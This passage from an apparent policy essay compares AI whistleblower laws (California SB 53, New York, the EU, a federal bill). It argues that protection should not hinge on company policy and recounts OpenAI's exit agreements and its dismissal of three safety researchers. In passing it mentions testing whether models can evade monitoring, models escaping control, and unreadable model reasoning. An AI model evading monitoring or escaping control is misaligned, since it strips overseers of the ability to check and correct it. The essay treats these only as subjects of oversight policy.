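An official who receives a complaint may not be able to judge whether a model is dangerous, but can check a clause in the policy against the register of tests. In California, where large developers must follow their published frameworks, any employee can also report a breach under the general whistleblower law without having to show a risk to life.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Suppose a company says publicly that it tests every model's ability to evade monitoring before staff use the model, and an engineer knows that the company skipped this test for the last three. She could report the statement as false. This could help when the promise appears only in the company's better-known policy, not in the separate framework it wrote for the law. The law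 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the company could argue that this one was.

A breach also makes it safer to show the government confidential evidence. A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company keeps it secret, and an employee who wrongly reveals one can face a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends the attorney general secret test results has a good claim to this immunity if the results show that the company broke its legal framework, but her immunity is much less clear if they show a danger and no violation.

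Companies have good reasons to want secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a rival's weights and methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

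A precise policy eases this conflict because an employee can often report a breach without revealing anything technical. For example, an employee could write, "The policy requires this test before launch, and the register has no result for it," which would be of no use to a competitor. The conflict is much worse when the danger comes from the model's design, as it did in OpenAI's dispute with three of its researchers in 2026.

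### The laws compared

| | Who is covered | Belief required | Does danger count without lawbreaking? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and the general law | Violations: any employee. Dangers: only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe | Yes, but only above a high threshold | In force; SB 53 since January 2026 |
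| New York, general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes, if it is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| European Union, Whistleblower Directive as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer for a report | Reasonable grounds to believe | Not by itself, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks | Directive in force; protection for AI Act reports due from August 2026 |
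| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Reasonable belief | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | A bill, still pending in early November |

In California, the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that might contribute to ten deaths in each of 20 unconnected incidents would not qualify. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

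The danger clause therefore does not cover attacks directed by people, however large. An employee who thought OpenAI was about to release, without safeguards, a model that could help hackers attack on a larger scale could not rely on that clause. But they could report a breach if the legal framework required those safeguards.

It is also unclear who may report a danger. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that the definition could include everyone in information security or only a few people on the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, and describes late bargaining with industry before the law passed.

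The rules on proof favour employees. Under the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can also order the company to halt the retaliation before the case ends, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff into silence.

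The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer, so an employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. One flaw is that employees may use the channel in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the procedure and still have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

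New York sets a much lower threshold for danger, since a significant risk to one person can be enough. It normally expects employees to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, a developer that ignores its own framework will be breaking the law in New York too. But most staff at the leading developers work in California.

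**European Union.** The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for AI in late 2025, before the protection for such reports was due to begin. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger or if authorities fail to act in time. However, it probably could not protect the job of an engineer who works for an American company in San Francisco.

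Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of violations and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. The text published by the U.S. Congress lists regulators, law enforcement and any member or committee of Congress as recipients, which would remove the doubt about whether reports to legislators are protected. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, add that the bill would protect internal reports and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration.

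In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the next Congress. That may help the bill, although it already has supporters in both parties.

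Other federal plans could weaken the state protections. One House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress removed California's duty to follow a published framework without creating a similar federal duty, an employee there could no longer report a breach of that duty, even if the state's whistleblower law survived.

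### Why protection should not depend on company policy

After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he appointed a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. Their draft report supported protecting employees who disclose dangers even when no law has been broken, but seemed to limit this protection to cases where the conduct violated "company policies". Bullock and Arnold (2025) strongly advised against that limit in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft, published by the Institute for Law & AI.

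Under such a law, employees could safely report their company for breaking any promise in its policy. A company with a demanding policy would therefore expose itself to more disclosures than a company with a vague policy or none. This would discourage companies from adopting strong policies such as Responsible Scaling Policies, because they could reduce their exposure by promising less. If they did, the law would protect fewer reports, and companies might take more risks than before.

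Suppose that two developers are each about to release a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and neither has working filters. The first company's policy forbids the release, while the second's promises only "appropriate safeguards". If employees were protected only when reporting a policy violation, an employee of the first company could safely warn the government, but an employee of the second would have to argue that its safeguards were not "appropriate". The first company's lawyers would soon notice that they could remove this protection by deleting the clause.

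Bullock and Arnold would instead base protection on how serious and how likely the danger is. They suggest using the wording of the federal law for government employees, which protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that a disclosure is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Both employees in the example could then speak, and the first company would gain nothing by weakening its policy.

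Versions of this test already exist. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses such a danger, and a federal railway law protects workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. A Colorado bill would have protected AI workers who reported a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic.

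Companies may worry that a test based on danger would let any anxious employee give away their secrets. The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting only reports to a designated government office that can handle them securely. Bullock and Arnold also recommend such an office because a warning is of little use if nobody in government knows what to do with it.

However, a law that protected only reports of danger would not help an engineer whose only evidence is that the company did not run a required test. Bullock and Arnold objected to making a policy violation a condition of protection, but their objection does not rule out a law that protects reports of either a danger or a violation.

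California now has both kinds of protection, but companies still have some incentive to write vague frameworks. Most employees can safely report only violations, and even safety staff cannot safely report a danger below the catastrophic threshold. For everything else, protection depends on what the company wrote in its framework, so a vaguer framework reduces what staff can safely report. Extending the "substantial and specific danger" test to all employees and contractors would remove most of that incentive.

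### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. When the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts.

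In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Lawyers for OpenAI staff also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the company's agreements broke rules against silencing people who report to the regulator.

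The letter was about the freedom to warn and did not depend on OpenAI having crossed a capability threshold. The written exit agreements still mattered a great deal, because reporters could quote them, lawyers could compare them with an existing rule, and OpenAI could not easily dismiss them as a misunderstanding.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, also resigned that spring and said his team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* compared his complaint with OpenAI's promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. The figure helped outsiders understand his complaint, but nobody could enforce the promise, and OpenAI closed the team the same week.

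Agreements of this kind still matter because so much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. They want the law to state that compensation for retaliation includes lost equity. They also want it to let foreign employees stay in the country while they pursue a claim, since losing a job can mean losing a visa.

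In the 2025 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contained no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could limit some public statements but not reports to regulators. It also said it used non-disparagement clauses only where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

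In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was pressing AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had helped popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

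The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of being the source. Its security staff examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential, and all three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's secrets outside the company.

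OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

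Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He answered that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the break-in, and Korbak says he spoke to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment on them.

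Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had access from earlier work and had asked OpenAI to remove it almost a year before. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself.

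Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could settle whether someone leaked. It had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. Korbak had posted that he was glad he could say openly how unhappy he was with the company. But OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and its later statement about Wang's access is hard to reconcile with the reason she says it gave her. OpenAI says it generally keeps personnel matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi suggests that the company may also have been influenced by an earlier case, when a dismissed researcher made public what it had told him and the company looked worse as a result.

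In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three did cite a written commitment, the company's September promise to place outside safety evaluators inside the company. They asked OpenAI to keep that promise and not use their dismissal as a pretext for abandoning it. OpenAI said it agreed and was completing contracts with evaluators. Because the promise was public, outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept it, but it did not protect the researchers' jobs.

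Staff could not cite a threshold for their main technical concern, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum for how readable a model's reasoning must be. A design that made the reasoning less readable would not violate the policy. The details of the design were also among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. A rule requiring a minimum score on a published readability test would have let staff report a failure without describing the design.

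Whistleblower law might not help them much either. Talking to METR or Greenblatt is not a protected disclosure under SB 53. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which could count as an internal report. But he would have to show that the report concerned a catastrophic danger or a violation, rather than just a choice about research. OpenAI could also argue that safety researchers who raise concerns are merely doing their jobs. Ganz and Koch warn that American states do not consistently protect such "duty speech", and want the law to cover it explicitly.

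The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody has to guess. Anthropic offered an example that same month, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures. A company could put such a rule in its safety policy:

> Staff assigned to an outside review may share any safety evidence with the reviewers named in the review contract, using channels the company records. They may not share weights or model architectures unless the head of safety agrees. If the company disciplines anyone over contact with a reviewer, it must tell that person in writing which of these rules they broke.

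Under this rule, Korbak would have been wrong to use disappearing messages, but he would have known that beforehand. OpenAI would have had to say whether its complaint was about the channel, the content or something else.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave it until 13 November to answer. They noted that when OpenAI replied to an earlier letter in August, it had not mentioned the two employees' warnings before the break-in.

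### Resignations and an open letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him days earlier. His warning drew wide attention. In it, he criticized the direction of the whole industry but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular clause. Anthropic had already removed its general promise to pause.

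David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. The charge is serious coming from someone who knew how the company described its safety work, but it is hard to check against a written policy. A regulator could have investigated a more specific claim, such as that a particular report had left out a failed test.

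In July, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter calling for AI development to slow down. Wang, who signed it, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the frontier companies' staff. A company can fire one critic far more easily than a tenth of its staff, and a letter about policy need not reveal secrets. The signatories were asking the US government to act, so they did not need to show that any company had broken its rules.

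After Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea of pacing. Coxon and the July signatories probably influenced the public debate more than a report of a missed test would have. But a company cannot learn from a general warning which release to stop, and an executive can agree with the warning and still launch the next model on schedule.
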